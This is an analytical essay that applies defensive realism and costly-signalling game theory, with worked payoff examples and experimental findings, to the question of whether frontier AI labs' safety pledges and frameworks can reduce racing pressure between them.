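# Whether AI companies' safety pledges can ease the race between them: a test from defensive realism

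## What is defensive realism, and why apply it to AI companies?

Defensive realism is a theory of international politics. Its adherents hold that states do best to seek security rather than as much power as they can get, that fear causes much of the rivalry between them, and that a state which wants only security can sometimes convince its rivals of this by holding back. Political scientists developed the theory for armies, navies and treaties, but in 2026 the companies that build the most capable AI systems began to describe their position in similar terms. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that their executives and researchers increasingly see a race they cannot safely slow on their own, and want governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field. Many of these companies have also published safety pledges. If the theory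 applies to companies as well as states, such a pledge might reassure a rival as a cut in arms can reassure a neighbouring state.

### Anarchy and the security dilemma

Defensive realism belongs to a wider family of theories called realism. As Jervis describes them in *Theories of International Relations*, all branches of realism treat states as the main actors and power and security as their main concerns. They also start from the fact that no authority stands above states to protect them or enforce their agreements. Scholars call this condition anarchy, by which they don't mean chaos. Under anarchy, a state that keeps its promise has nobody to appeal to when the other side breaks its own.

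In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) explained the trouble this causes with Rousseau's story of the Stag Hunt. Hunters can trap a stag and eat well if they all stay at their posts, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter ranks the outcomes the same way, from best to worst: trapping the stag together, chasing a rabbit while the others wait, everyone chasing rabbits, and waiting at his post while someone else runs. No hunter wants to cheat, but one who doubts his companions will still go for the rabbit, and if he voices his doubts, the others become likelier to go too.

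The better-known Prisoner's Dilemma differs only in that each player most prefers to defect while the other cooperates. In a single round, the rational choice is therefore to defect whatever the other player does.

States have difficulties that the hunters lack. A government may be content with things as they are but unable to bind its successors. Many of the things a state does to protect itself also make other states less safe, which is the security dilemma. John Herz coined the term in 1950, and the Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (2022) describes the usual result as a spiral of hostility that leaves neither side better off. Jervis contrasts this with life within a country, where a householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars. Britain before the First World War needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could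 raid any coast or cut off any country's trade. When Germany built a large fleet, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, complained that German naval superiority would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any closer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct, because the German fleet was an instrument against Britain, but the British overlooked that German colonies and trade were already vulnerable to the British fleet.

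Jervis also cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built, or if both did. If both built, Britain would have wasted money but would be no worse off strategically. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off, so building seemed better for Britain. The comparison left out the case in which neither side built.

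### Can rivals learn each other's motives?

Realists disagree about how much of this a state can escape. Offensive realists think the world is so uncertain that a state must plan for the worst and seek dominance in its region, even when it is satisfied with what it has. Defensive realists answer that planning for the worst is expensive and frightens neighbours who meant no harm, which can leave the state less secure.

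The underlying dispute is about whether states can know one another's motives. According to Montgomery's (2006) summary in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, offensive realists maintain that they cannot, whereas defensive realists argue that a state can reveal its motives by changing its military posture. Montgomery thinks the defensive realists' account is incomplete, because the acts that would prove a state's good intentions will often leave it more exposed if its neighbour turns out to be an aggressor. Whether a state can take that risk depends partly on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether it is easier to gain by moving first or to stay safe while holding back.

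Two main kinds of motive matter here. A *security seeker* would hold back if it were confident that others would too, while a *greedy actor* would exploit others' restraint even if it faced no threat. The word "greedy" comes from Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997). He chose it because "expansionist" and "aggressive" blur the difference between a state that expands out of fear and one that expands because it wants more. A state that is greedy in Glaser's sense may also be afraid.

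Telling greedy states from security seekers matters because the right policy towards one can be the wrong policy towards the other. Glaser (2024) notes in *Fear Factor* that the standard advice for dealing with a greedy state is to deter it, but a military build-up aimed at a state that is merely insecure may feed the fear that drives it. The opposite mistake is also possible. In the late 1930s the British historian E. H. Carr urged Britain to appease Nazi Germany because he thought that German expansion would be limited and that Britain was too weak to resist it. Concessions might have satisfied a security seeker, but Hitler's Germany was a greedy state and treated them as an opportunity. Carr cut the passages urging appeasement when his book was reprinted in 1946.

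### Frontier labs and safety frameworks

A frontier lab is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models. A model is the trained system behind a product such as a chatbot. In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose AI division is Google DeepMind, make the strongest publicly available models. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, grades the safety practices of those three companies and six others: Meta and xAI in the United States, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek in China, and Mistral in Europe. xAI now belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX.

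Most of the American labs have published a safety framework, a document that states which model capabilities the lab treats as dangerous and what it will do when they appear. The first dates from September 2023. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and reported that twelve companies had one by December 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that the number had more than doubled that year. The Future of Life Institute found no published framework at any of the three Chinese companies.

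In a typical framework, the lab first sets thresholds, such as the point at which a model could help a novice make a biological weapon or could automate AI research at an expert level. It then tests its models at set times, usually before release and often during training. When a model comes near a threshold, the lab adds safeguards against misuse and tightens security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system and that a thief could copy. If the safeguards fall short, the lab stops.

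That last step matters most to a competitor, since the others take time and money, while stopping would make a lab lose ground to its rivals. METR found conditions for halting a model's release in nine of the twelve frameworks, and conditions for halting its development in eight. All twelve also provided for their own revision, and labs have since revised them. METR compared version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and its *Published company policies* now lists version 3.4. Jervis's point that governments cannot bind their successors applies here too, because a company's current policy does not bind its later versions.

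### From states to labs

Kenneth Waltz's structural theory, which made anarchy central to modern realism, began as an analogy between states and firms in a market. Jervis later remarked that the analogy may have been faulty, because firms in an oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers, tend to seek cooperation. Since the theory began with markets, applying it to companies is less odd than it sounds, but each of its terms needs a counterpart.

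| Between states | Between frontier labs |
|---|---|
| Arms | Model capability, with the computing power, staff and research speed that produce it |
| Security | Enough money, talent and computing power to stay at the frontier, and confidence that no less careful rival will get to dangerous capabilities first |
| Attack | Using a lead to put rivals out of reach or out of business |
| Restraint | Training more slowly, testing for longer, delaying or withholding a model |
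| Being exploited | Holding back while rivals carry on |

Defensive realism fits AI companies least well in what it says about arms. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend to agree that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a single weapon. Some formal models therefore combine the security dilemma with features of a patent race, in which the first to finish wins a prize. A lab that trains a stronger model may want to overtake a rival, avoid being overtaken, or sell a better product, and these motives look much the same from outside.

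The concept of attack also needs adapting, since one lab cannot invade another. The nearest equivalent would be a lead that rivals could never close. Many in the industry expect such a lead from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their own successors, so that the lab in front pulls further ahead. A milder equivalent is taking a rival's business. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Defense Department cut its use of the model and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's safety concerns. Even if OpenAI meant no harm, other labs could conclude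 that a company that refuses such a demand may lose the work to a competitor.

Most writing on a security dilemma in AI concerns governments, especially those of the United States and China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is part of that literature, but one of its warnings, that humanity could lose control of AI altogether in a race, also applies to companies. Unlike the winner of a naval race, which at least gains naval superiority, a lab that wins an AI race by cutting corners might share in the disaster. Even an ambitious lab therefore has some reason to prefer that everyone slow down, provided its leaders believe the danger is real.

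Several labs say they do prefer it. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. The head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that each attached heavy conditions and none committed to moving first. Anthropic's terms, quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*, are that several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and that each could verify that the others had stopped.

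These statements fit a Stag Hunt, in which each hunter will stay if the others do. The headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) instead describes a Prisoner's Dilemma. Which game the companies are in determines whether a pledge can have any effect.

### What it would mean for a pledge to work

Racing pressure is the incentive to develop AI faster or less cautiously because rivals may otherwise get ahead. A pledge lowers this pressure when a rival changes its own pace or caution *because it believes the pledge*. This test is narrower than asking whether pledges are useful. A pledge might make the company that wrote it safer, or give lawmakers a text to copy, without slowing any competitor. It also wouldn't count if a competitor slowed down because it lacked computer chips.

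A small calculation shows what belief can and cannot do. Take two labs that must each either hold back or race, and score the outcomes in the Stag Hunt's order: 4 if both hold back, 3 for racing while the other holds back, 2 if both race, and 1 for holding back alone. (Jervis only ranks the outcomes; the scores are for illustration.) Let *p* be the probability, in one lab's eyes, that its rival will hold back. Then:

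- holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*;
- racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*.

Holding back is the better choice once *p* exceeds one half. A rival's pledge that raises *p* from 0.4 to 0.6 therefore works, because it leads this lab to slow down.

If the lab is greedy, the top two scores swap, because it most prefers to race while the other holds back. Holding back is then worth 1 + 2*p* and racing 2 + 2*p*. Racing scores one point higher at every value of *p*, so the lab would race even if it completely believed its rival's pledge.

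The security seeker's threshold also rises with how much it would lose by holding back alone. Jervis held that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. If the lab's payoff from holding back alone is, say, −5 instead of 1, it needs to be at least 87.5 per cent sure that its rival will hold back too before restraint is the better choice. A vague promise is unlikely to produce that much confidence, especially since a greedy lab could publish the same promise in the hope that others would slow down. Defensive realists therefore look for costly signals, which are acts that an actor with other motives would lose too much by copying.

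### Two differences from states

AI companies are subject to laws and government orders, while states have no comparable authority above them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered the suspension of Anthropic's model Fable 5 within days of its public release. In November a report for California's governor proposed giving California the power to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. But legal oversight of the companies is incomplete. Six American companies agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by the end of 2026, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish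 their work.

Labs also seek profit. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, and investors who pay such a price expect growth. Jervis thought something similar could happen among states. Where a military-industrial complex gives a country its own reasons to value arms, he thought, even powers content with the status quo will find it especially hard to cooperate. Weapons are still chiefly an expense for most governments, whereas a frontier lab sells the models that alarm its rivals.

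## How can an actor prove that it wants only security?

Game theorists call a promise cheap talk if making it doesn't leave the sender worse off, and a greedy lab can make one as easily as a security seeker. A costly signal is harder to fake. Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that an honest sender need not lose anything by sending one, since the signal only has to hurt a sender who is lying. The difficulty is finding an act that only a security seeker would be willing to take.

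### Kydd's model of reassurance

The political scientist Andrew Kydd modeled when such an act exists. His main finding, in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000), is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they will take bigger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy players will. His main historical case is Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader. Kydd developed the model further in a 2005 book, and *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) restates it with simple numbers.

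Each of the two players is either a security seeker or greedy. A security seeker has the preferences of the Stag Hunt. It scores 2 if both cooperate, 1 if it defects while the other cooperates, 0 if both defect and −1 if it cooperates alone. For a greedy player the top two scores are swapped, so it has the preferences of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player knows its own type but not the other's. Kydd defines trust as a player's prior belief about the probability that the other is a security seeker.

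The two players play two rounds. They choose at the same moment, see what the other did, revise their trust and choose again. The first round uses the same scores multiplied by a weight, α, so with α at 0.5 it matters half as much as the second. Since nothing follows the second round, a greedy player always defects there, and a security seeker cooperates only if its trust is high enough.

In the first round, a greedy player can defect and reveal its type, or it can cooperate to pass for a security seeker and then cheat in the second round. If little is at stake in the first round, waiting is the better plan, so the other player cannot reliably infer anything from its cooperation. If a great deal is at stake, even a security seeker will not risk cooperating. Kydd's result concerns the stakes in between, at which security seekers cooperate and greedy players defect, so each player's first move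 reveals its type. Economists call this a separating equilibrium. In a pooling equilibrium, both types make the same move and observers learn nothing.

The limits of that middle range follow from the scores. Let *t* be the level of trust, and suppose each player expects security seekers to cooperate and greedy players to defect in the first round.

- A security seeker that cooperates expects α(2*t* − (1 − *t*)) in the first round. In the second it expects 2*t*, because two security seekers who have recognised each other will go on cooperating. If it defects, it expects α*t* and then nothing, because the other player now takes it for greedy. Cooperating is better as long as α(1 − 2*t*) is less than 2*t*.
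- A greedy player that defects expects 2α*t* and then nothing. If it cooperates, it expects α(*t* − (1 − *t*)) and then 2*t* from exploiting a security seeker it has fooled. Defecting is better as long as α is greater than 2*t*.

When trust is one third, the two types therefore separate if α lies between 2/3 and 2. When trust is one tenth, α must lie between 0.2 and 0.25. Once trust reaches one half, there is no upper limit. The lower limit is always below the upper one, so some suitable first step exists however little the players trust each other. Kydd drew the same conclusion in his book. But distrustful players need a smaller step and have much less room for error in choosing it.

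The range exists because the two types lose different amounts by cooperating. Both lose equally if the other player exploits them, but the greedy player also gives up the gain from exploiting the other. The security seeker never wanted that gain, so it will always accept a little more risk than the greedy player. This suggests that labs could start with a step whose failure they could survive, such as a short delay to one model. The delay would have to be long enough that a greedy lab would rather use the time to get ahead.

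### Four ways to pay for a signal

In Kydd's model, a greedy player gives up an opportunity when it disguises itself. Sending other signals means giving up money, reputation or freedom of action. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. A leader *ties hands* by creating a penalty for breaking the commitment later, typically by making a public promise that voters will remember. A leader *sinks costs* by spending something at once, as when a government mobilises troops. In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely than sinking costs does.

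Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two kinds of costly signal differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the sender's later conduct affects it. Combining these differences gives four kinds of signal, two of which Fearon had left out. The last column of the table adds a hypothetical equivalent for a lab.

| Kind of cost | When it falls | Does later conduct affect it? | What a lab might do |
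|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | At once | No | Withhold a finished model for three months |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it falls only if the promise is broken | Make a promise whose breach would drive away staff and customers |
| Instalment cost | Later | No | Sign a contract to pay outside testers for years |
| Reducible cost | At once | Yes, the sender can earn some or all of it back | Pay a deposit that it recovers by keeping its word |

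Quek's example of an instalment cost is an American nuclear base abroad. Building the base is a sunk cost, but guarding and running it is a yearly expense, which Quek estimates at about $260 million for one such base in a NATO country. Bomb shelters are an example of a reducible cost. They are expensive to build, but a government that goes to war recovers part of the expense because fewer of its citizens die. Similarly, President Kennedy evacuated military families from the American base at Guantanamo during the Cuban Missile Crisis, which made his threat more believable because fewer Americans would die in a war. Most real signals combine several kinds of cost.

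Quek also tested how credible people find each kind of signal. In an online survey of 1,707 American adults, respondents read about a country that threatened war over territory and had attached a cost of 0, 2 or 10 to the threat, on a scale where 10 was extremely costly. They rated the chance that it would carry out the threat from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). For sunk costs, the average rating was 3.42 at a cost of 0, 2.99 at 2 and 4.27 at 10. Tying hands produced the same pattern, at 4.45, 4.18 and 4.91. Instalment costs made little clear difference. Only reducible costs raised the rating at both steps, from 3.11 to 4.04 and then to 4.95.

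So for three of the four kinds, a low-cost signal was no more credible than a costless one. One possible reason, which Fearon had suggested, is that a sender who accepts only a small cost seems to lack the resolve to accept a larger one. Quek's respondents were members of the public judging threats, so the results are weak evidence of how one lab would judge another's promise of restraint. But they count against the assumption that every small cost adds a little credibility.

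Promises of restraint are probably harder to make believable than threats. Yoder gives several reasons, the first being how a leader's own public reacts. Voters may punish a leader who threatens war and backs down, because that looks weak, but a hawkish public may not mind if the leader breaks a promise of restraint towards an adversary. Experiments have found that leaders are punished less for breaking assurances than for backing down from threats, or not punished at all. A lab's investors might react similarly, since some would be pleased if the lab gained customers by breaking a safety promise.

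As Montgomery noted, honest restraint also leaves the sender exposed, whereas a state that means to carry out its threat loses nothing by tying its hands. The danger comes from other rivals as well as the one the sender wants to reassure. If a lab slows down to calm one competitor, all the others can overtake it.

Motives can be hard to judge even when the act is plain. In the 1930s Nazi Germany explained its aggression as an effort to reunite ethnic Germans, which made its aims seem limited. Apparent restraint can be just as ambiguous. A lab that holds back a model may be worried about safety, or it may lack the chips to serve the model to customers.

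### A worked example with two labs

Take two labs again, with scores invented for illustration. Holding back alone now scores 0, where it scored 1 in the earlier example.

| Outcome for the lab | Security seeker | Greedy lab |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 3 |
| It races and the rival holds back | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It alone holds back | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the security seeker believes its rival will hold back with probability *p*. By the same calculation, holding back is worth 4*p* to the security seeker and racing is worth 2 + *p*, so it holds back only if *p* is at least 2/3. The greedy lab still races, whatever it believes about its rival.

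Suppose one lab tries to reassure a rival that is a security seeker. The rival will hold back if it believes the signal and race if it does not. If the lab fails to convince the rival, both race and the lab scores 2. If it succeeds, a security seeker also holds back and scores 4, while a greedy lab races and scores 5. Being believed is therefore worth 2 points to a security seeker and 3 to a greedy lab.

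A signal that works like an entry fee, with the same upfront charge for both types, cannot separate them, because the greedy lab values being believed more than the security seeker does. If the fee is 1, both will pay it. If it is 2.5, the security seeker drops out and the greedy lab still pays. Only a fee above 3 would stop the greedy lab, and the security seeker would not pay that either. Kydd's first round avoids this problem because it takes away a chance to exploit the other player, which only the greedy type wanted.

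Outside checks can have a similar effect. Suppose inspectors would catch a cheating lab early, so that its rival could start racing again before falling far behind. The greedy lab's 5 then drops to, say, 2.5. Let the signal cost 1:

- The security seeker signals, holds back and gets 4 − 1 = 3, which beats the 2 it would get in a race.
- If the greedy lab signals and cheats, it gets 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, which is worse than 2.
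- If the greedy lab signals and keeps its word, it gets 3 − 1 = 2. That is no better than staying silent, and with a cost even slightly above 1 it would be worse.

Only the security seeker has a reason to send the signal, so a rival who sees it can believe it.

If the signal reduced a lab's payoff by only 0.5, the greedy lab would send it too. It would then keep its promise, because holding back would give it 2.5 and cheating only 2. The rival would learn nothing about the lab's motives, but it could safely hold back. Checks can therefore ease a race either by helping rivals identify the security seekers or by making cheating unprofitable for all labs, whatever their motives.

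All of this depends on how much a lab can gain by cheating before anyone responds, which is a matter of the offence-defence balance.

### What happened when people played the game

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, in an economics laboratory at Purdue University. They collected 8,046 observations over 18 sessions. For each game, a computer paired the players at random and told them their own type. The chance that a player's partner was a security seeker was one-third, one-half or two-thirds.

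In the second round, a security seeker earned $1 in real money if both players cooperated, 67 cents for defecting against a cooperator, 33 cents if both defected and nothing for cooperating alone. For greedy players, the top two amounts were reversed. These amounts are the scores from Kydd's model converted into cents. The first-round payments were the same amounts multiplied by one of six weights between 0.2 and 2. Between rounds, the players guessed their partner's type and said how confident they were. A correct guess earned 50 cents.

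Yoder and Haynes deliberately chose conditions that favoured cooperation. According to the model, security seekers should cooperate in the first round in 17 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, and every pair of security seekers should cooperate in the second round in 14.

The players responded to the stakes as Kydd expected. As the first round became more important, both types cooperated less, but the greedy players' cooperation dropped off sooner. Security seekers made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves when the first round's weight was 0.2, and nearly 85 per cent when it was 2. Players noticed this and trusted cooperative moves more when they were riskier. Pairs of security seekers also did best at middling stakes, where cooperative moves were both fairly common and fairly believable.

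The amount of cooperation fell short. Averaged over all levels of trust, pairs of security seekers cooperated in the second round just over 40 per cent of the time at a weight of 0.6, which produced the most cooperation. Even with trust at two thirds, the best rate was 54 per cent. With trust at one third, such pairs failed to cooperate between 60 and 80 per cent of the time, even at middling stakes. Kydd had argued that initial distrust need not prevent reassurance, but for these players it made reassurance harder.

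Many security seekers were too pessimistic about their partners. When cooperating in the first round was the rational choice, they defected 43.4 per cent of the time. With high trust and a weight of 0.6, a player who cooperated first could expect to earn 91 cents, and a player who defected only 65. Yoder and Haynes compared security seekers who cooperated when it was rational with those who defected. After seeing a partner cooperate, the cooperators raised their trust by 0.254 on average, and the defectors by 0.189. The defectors also guessed their partner's type correctly less often, 65 per cent of the time against 79 per cent for the cooperators.

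Some of the defectors may just have disliked risk. But Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism describes how some people behave, even though it is wrong about what rational states must do. They see worst-case thinking as a trait that only some decision-makers have. If so, whether a lab believes a rival's pledge could depend partly on who runs the lab.

The experiment is only rough evidence about executives, who have advisers, far more time and much more at stake than a dollar, all of which might lead them to act more as the model predicts. But the students' decision was easier in other ways, because they had information that no lab has about its competitors. They knew the exact odds that their partner was greedy and exactly what each outcome would pay, and they saw their partner's first move with no possibility of error.

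### What if intentions change?

Offensive realists such as John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato doubt that any signal can prove a state wants only security. One of their objections is that a greedy state will also hold back if doing so is fairly safe, while even a peaceful state won't if it is dangerous. Yoder and Haynes call this the Goldilocks problem. Kydd replies that his model always contains a middle range of stakes, where holding back is too risky for a greedy state but not for a peaceful one.

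A harder objection is that intentions change. Rosato distinguishes what a state plans now from what it will plan after reconsidering. Governments fall, and leaders who stay in office change their minds. A signal might reveal a state's current intentions perfectly and still be a poor guide to its intentions five years later. Kydd's middle range doesn't answer this objection, because his players keep the same type throughout.

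Glaser's reply is more useful here. He argues that a state should weigh the danger of trusting against the danger of making a peaceful neighbour more afraid. Kydd and Glaser both hold that a rational state can't ignore the evidence in a costly signal and treat every possible enemy as a certain one. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) debated this with Rosato in *Correspondence*, responding to his article on the intentions of great powers.

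On this view, a security seeker has to weigh the possibility that its rival's motives will change like any other risk. In the worked example, suppose it is certain that the rival is also a security seeker today but fears that the rival may turn greedy and start to race. It needs a two-thirds chance that the rival will show restraint, so it can tolerate up to a one-third chance of such a change. If it is only 80 per cent sure of the rival's present motives, it can tolerate up to a one-sixth chance. If holding back alone would be a catastrophe, scoring −10 instead of 0, it can tolerate only about an 8 per cent chance, even when it is certain of the rival's present motives.

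Rosato is right that a signal can't guarantee a state's future intentions, but that doesn't mean states must always assume the worst. His objection is strongest when those intentions are likely to change and the states harmed by the change could not recover.

### When the sender is about to become much stronger

A state is more likely to change its conduct when its power changes. Yoder explains that a rising state has a reason to behave well while it is weak, whatever its aims, because bad behaviour might provoke stronger states to stop its rise. In the early 2000s China had shown little sign of wanting to overturn the international order, but American observers could not tell whether it accepted that order or was waiting until it was strong enough to change it.

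Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider an extreme case of this problem. They imagine that the United States is about to build AI powerful enough to give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could get its way in every area of power indefinitely. They are not sure that such an advantage is possible. But other governments might fear that the United States would use it to destroy their sovereignty, and might start a war to prevent this. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince these governments beforehand that it would hold back.

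Patell and Guest identify two obstacles. The first, the *power shift problem*, is that a loss which seems large today may look trivial beside what the United States could gain once it has the advantage. The second, the *type shift problem*, is that US aims may change, because new people take office or because the same people come to want more as dominance gets closer.

Their formal model shows why spending money upfront would not prove restraint. A war would cost the United States an amount *c*. A restrained government gains nothing from using its advantage, while an aggressive one gains *V*. To avoid the war, the restrained government will pay up to *c* for a signal, and the aggressive one will pay up to *c* + *V*, because peace also gives it the chance to dominate later. Any price high enough to deter the aggressive government therefore also deters the restrained one. The same problem arises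 in the example of the two labs, where being believed was worth 2 to the security seeker and 3 to the greedy lab. Instalment costs fail for the same reason, since the sender pays them whatever it does.

Tying hands can work in the model if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as *V*. Both kinds of government then hold back, so other states have no need to start a war even though they still don't know which kind they face. Patell and Guest doubt that the damage to a government's reputation would be a large enough penalty in practice. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained by it. Foreign governments normally punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate in future, but a state with a decisive advantage might no longer need their cooperation.

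Patell and Guest think reducible costs, which a state can later recover, are more promising. In Quek's examples, the state recovers the cost by fighting. Patell and Guest instead have it recover the cost by holding back. For instance, the United States could leave assets with a third party that would keep them if the United States broke its word. But the assets would have to be worth more to the United States than domination.

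They give a condition for the type shift problem. Let *p* be the probability that a government that is restrained now will have become aggressive by the time it has the advantage, and let *L* be what another state would lose if that happened. That state will refrain from war only if *p* is no greater than its own cost of war divided by *L*. For example, if losing its sovereignty would be twenty times as bad as the war, any chance of a change above 5 per cent is too high.

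These results assume that everyone is sure the advantage is coming. Patell and Guest argue that real governments would be unsure whether it is possible, whether the United States is on course to get it, and whether Washington would use it for conquest. If a government puts the chance of the first at one half, and the chance of each later step, given the one before, at one half as well, it sees a one in eight chance of the outcome it fears. A signal only has to bring that fear below the level at which war seems worthwhile, and keep it there until the balance of power changes again.

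Patell and Guest write about the United States government rather than companies, mainly because an army or an intelligence agency would presumably carry out the acts that other countries fear. Much of their reasoning still applies to frontier labs. A lab that expects recursive self-improvement to give it a permanent lead may accept a few months of lost sales to keep its rivals calm, and those rivals can't easily distinguish that calculation from sincere caution. A lab's motives can also change when its chief executive leaves, when new shareholders expect higher profits, or when the same managers find themselves far ahead.

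A state that distrusts the United States in this model must decide whether to start a war, whereas a lab that distrusts a competitor can keep building, which does it far less harm and may even earn it money. The lab also has less to lose from misplaced trust than a state that could be conquered. But if that loss is large compared with the harm it would suffer from racing, a small suspicion is enough to keep it in the race. In this respect, a lab may be harder to reassure than a government.

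Labs are better placed than states in another respect. Patell and Guest worry that a dominant state would outgrow everyone who could punish it, but a lab that has outgrown all its competitors is still subject to a government. A government-enforced penalty could therefore make a lab's promise believable even after its competitors had lost the power to retaliate.

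## When does the balance of offence and defence let restraint be believed?

In the worked example, a security seeker that held back alone scored 0, so it would hold back only if it thought its rival at least two-thirds likely to do the same. If it could catch up soon after a rival cheated, it might score 1.5 instead. Holding back would then be worth 4*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*) = 1.5 + 2.5*p*, while racing would still be worth 2 + *p*, so the required probability would fall to one third. (For any score *s* below 2, the threshold is (2 − *s*)/(3 − *s*).) The threshold falls because the lab would lose less if its rival raced, even though its motives and what it knows about its rival are the same.

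Jervis saw the same effect among hunters and states. A hunter who will starve unless he eats today may go after the rabbit even if he trusts his companions. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could be relaxed about trouble on the Continent because, as an island, it could stop an aggressor after he had shown his intentions. Austria, surrounded by strong neighbours, would have been in grave danger by then, so it claimed a right to interfere in other countries' internal affairs. A state that can survive a first betrayal can wait to see what the other side does instead of having to guess.

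### Jervis's two variables

Jervis traced the severity of the security dilemma to the offence-defence balance and to whether offensive and defensive forces can be told apart. The offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. This depends partly on how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. For example, if 50 cents is enough and one state adds $8 billion of such forces, its neighbour restores its own safety with $4 billion, the first state answers with $2 billion, and the race dies out. If offsetting a dollar takes $1.50, the additions grow from $8 billion to $12 billion to $18 billion and keep growing.

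The balance also depends on whether states do better to strike first with the forces they have or to wait, which matters most in a crisis. Bismarck's wars had been quick and decisive, with fairly low losses, and before 1914 most European leaders wrongly expected the next war to be the same. Because they believed attack had the advantage, they armed heavily, and once war seemed likely each side felt it had to move first. Trenches and machine guns instead gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis remarks that if the leaders had known this beforehand, they would have rushed for their own trenches rather than the enemy's territory.

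Differentiation is whether observers can tell measures that only protect from measures that also threaten. A fort cannot advance into a neighbour's land, but heavy mobile guns are especially useful for breaking through a neighbour's forts. Where such differences are plain, states that want only security can recognise one another by the weapons they buy. They also get warning of an attack, because an aggressor must first build offensive weapons, and they can agree to ban those weapons.

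Diplomats at the disarmament talks between the world wars disagreed about whether anyone could tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought the answer depended on which end of the weapon one was looking at. John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that even if the border was blurred, some weapons clearly fell on one side or the other. Both had a point. Anti-aircraft weapons seem obviously defensive, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences to cover the battlefield.

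### Four worlds

The two variables combine into four possible worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell offence from defence** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and act like aggressors | A security dilemma, but peaceful states may find policies that keep them all safe |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states can act differently from aggressors and get warning | Doubly stable |

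Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous world. Jervis places most periods of history in the top right-hand corner. Fortifications usually favour the defender, but the armies and mobile guns that support them can also attack. Observers there learn little from the kind of weapons a state buys and rather more from the amount, and they can safely react slowly.

For the bottom left-hand corner, Jervis imagines two nuclear powers that keep their missiles on submarines when the technology for hunting submarines is very good. A peaceful state could show good faith by not threatening the other's submarines, though it would be tempted to threaten them for its own protection. Jervis thought the doubly stable world would have existed in the first decade of the twentieth century if governments had understood the weapons they already had.

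Some realists deny that conditions vary this much. Rosato argues in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. But an actor that weighs probabilities at all will hold back more readily when a mistake would harm it less.

### How a state can show that it means no harm

Glaser (2003), in *Structural Realism in a more complex world*, argues that a rational state should consider every means to security. Sometimes that means building up arms, but it can also mean restraint in building forces, or signalling benign motives through an institution. Glaser's three ways of showing those motives are arms control, defensive postures and unilateral restraint.

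In arms control, a state accepts a limit on weapons that are useful for attack. A greedy state loses more by this than a security seeker does, so when a state signs, its rivals learn something about its motives, and they accept the same limit. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI and pointed to the agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. But a company gives up almost nothing by merely proposing a treaty. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he did not think the proposal was a genuine call to slow down.

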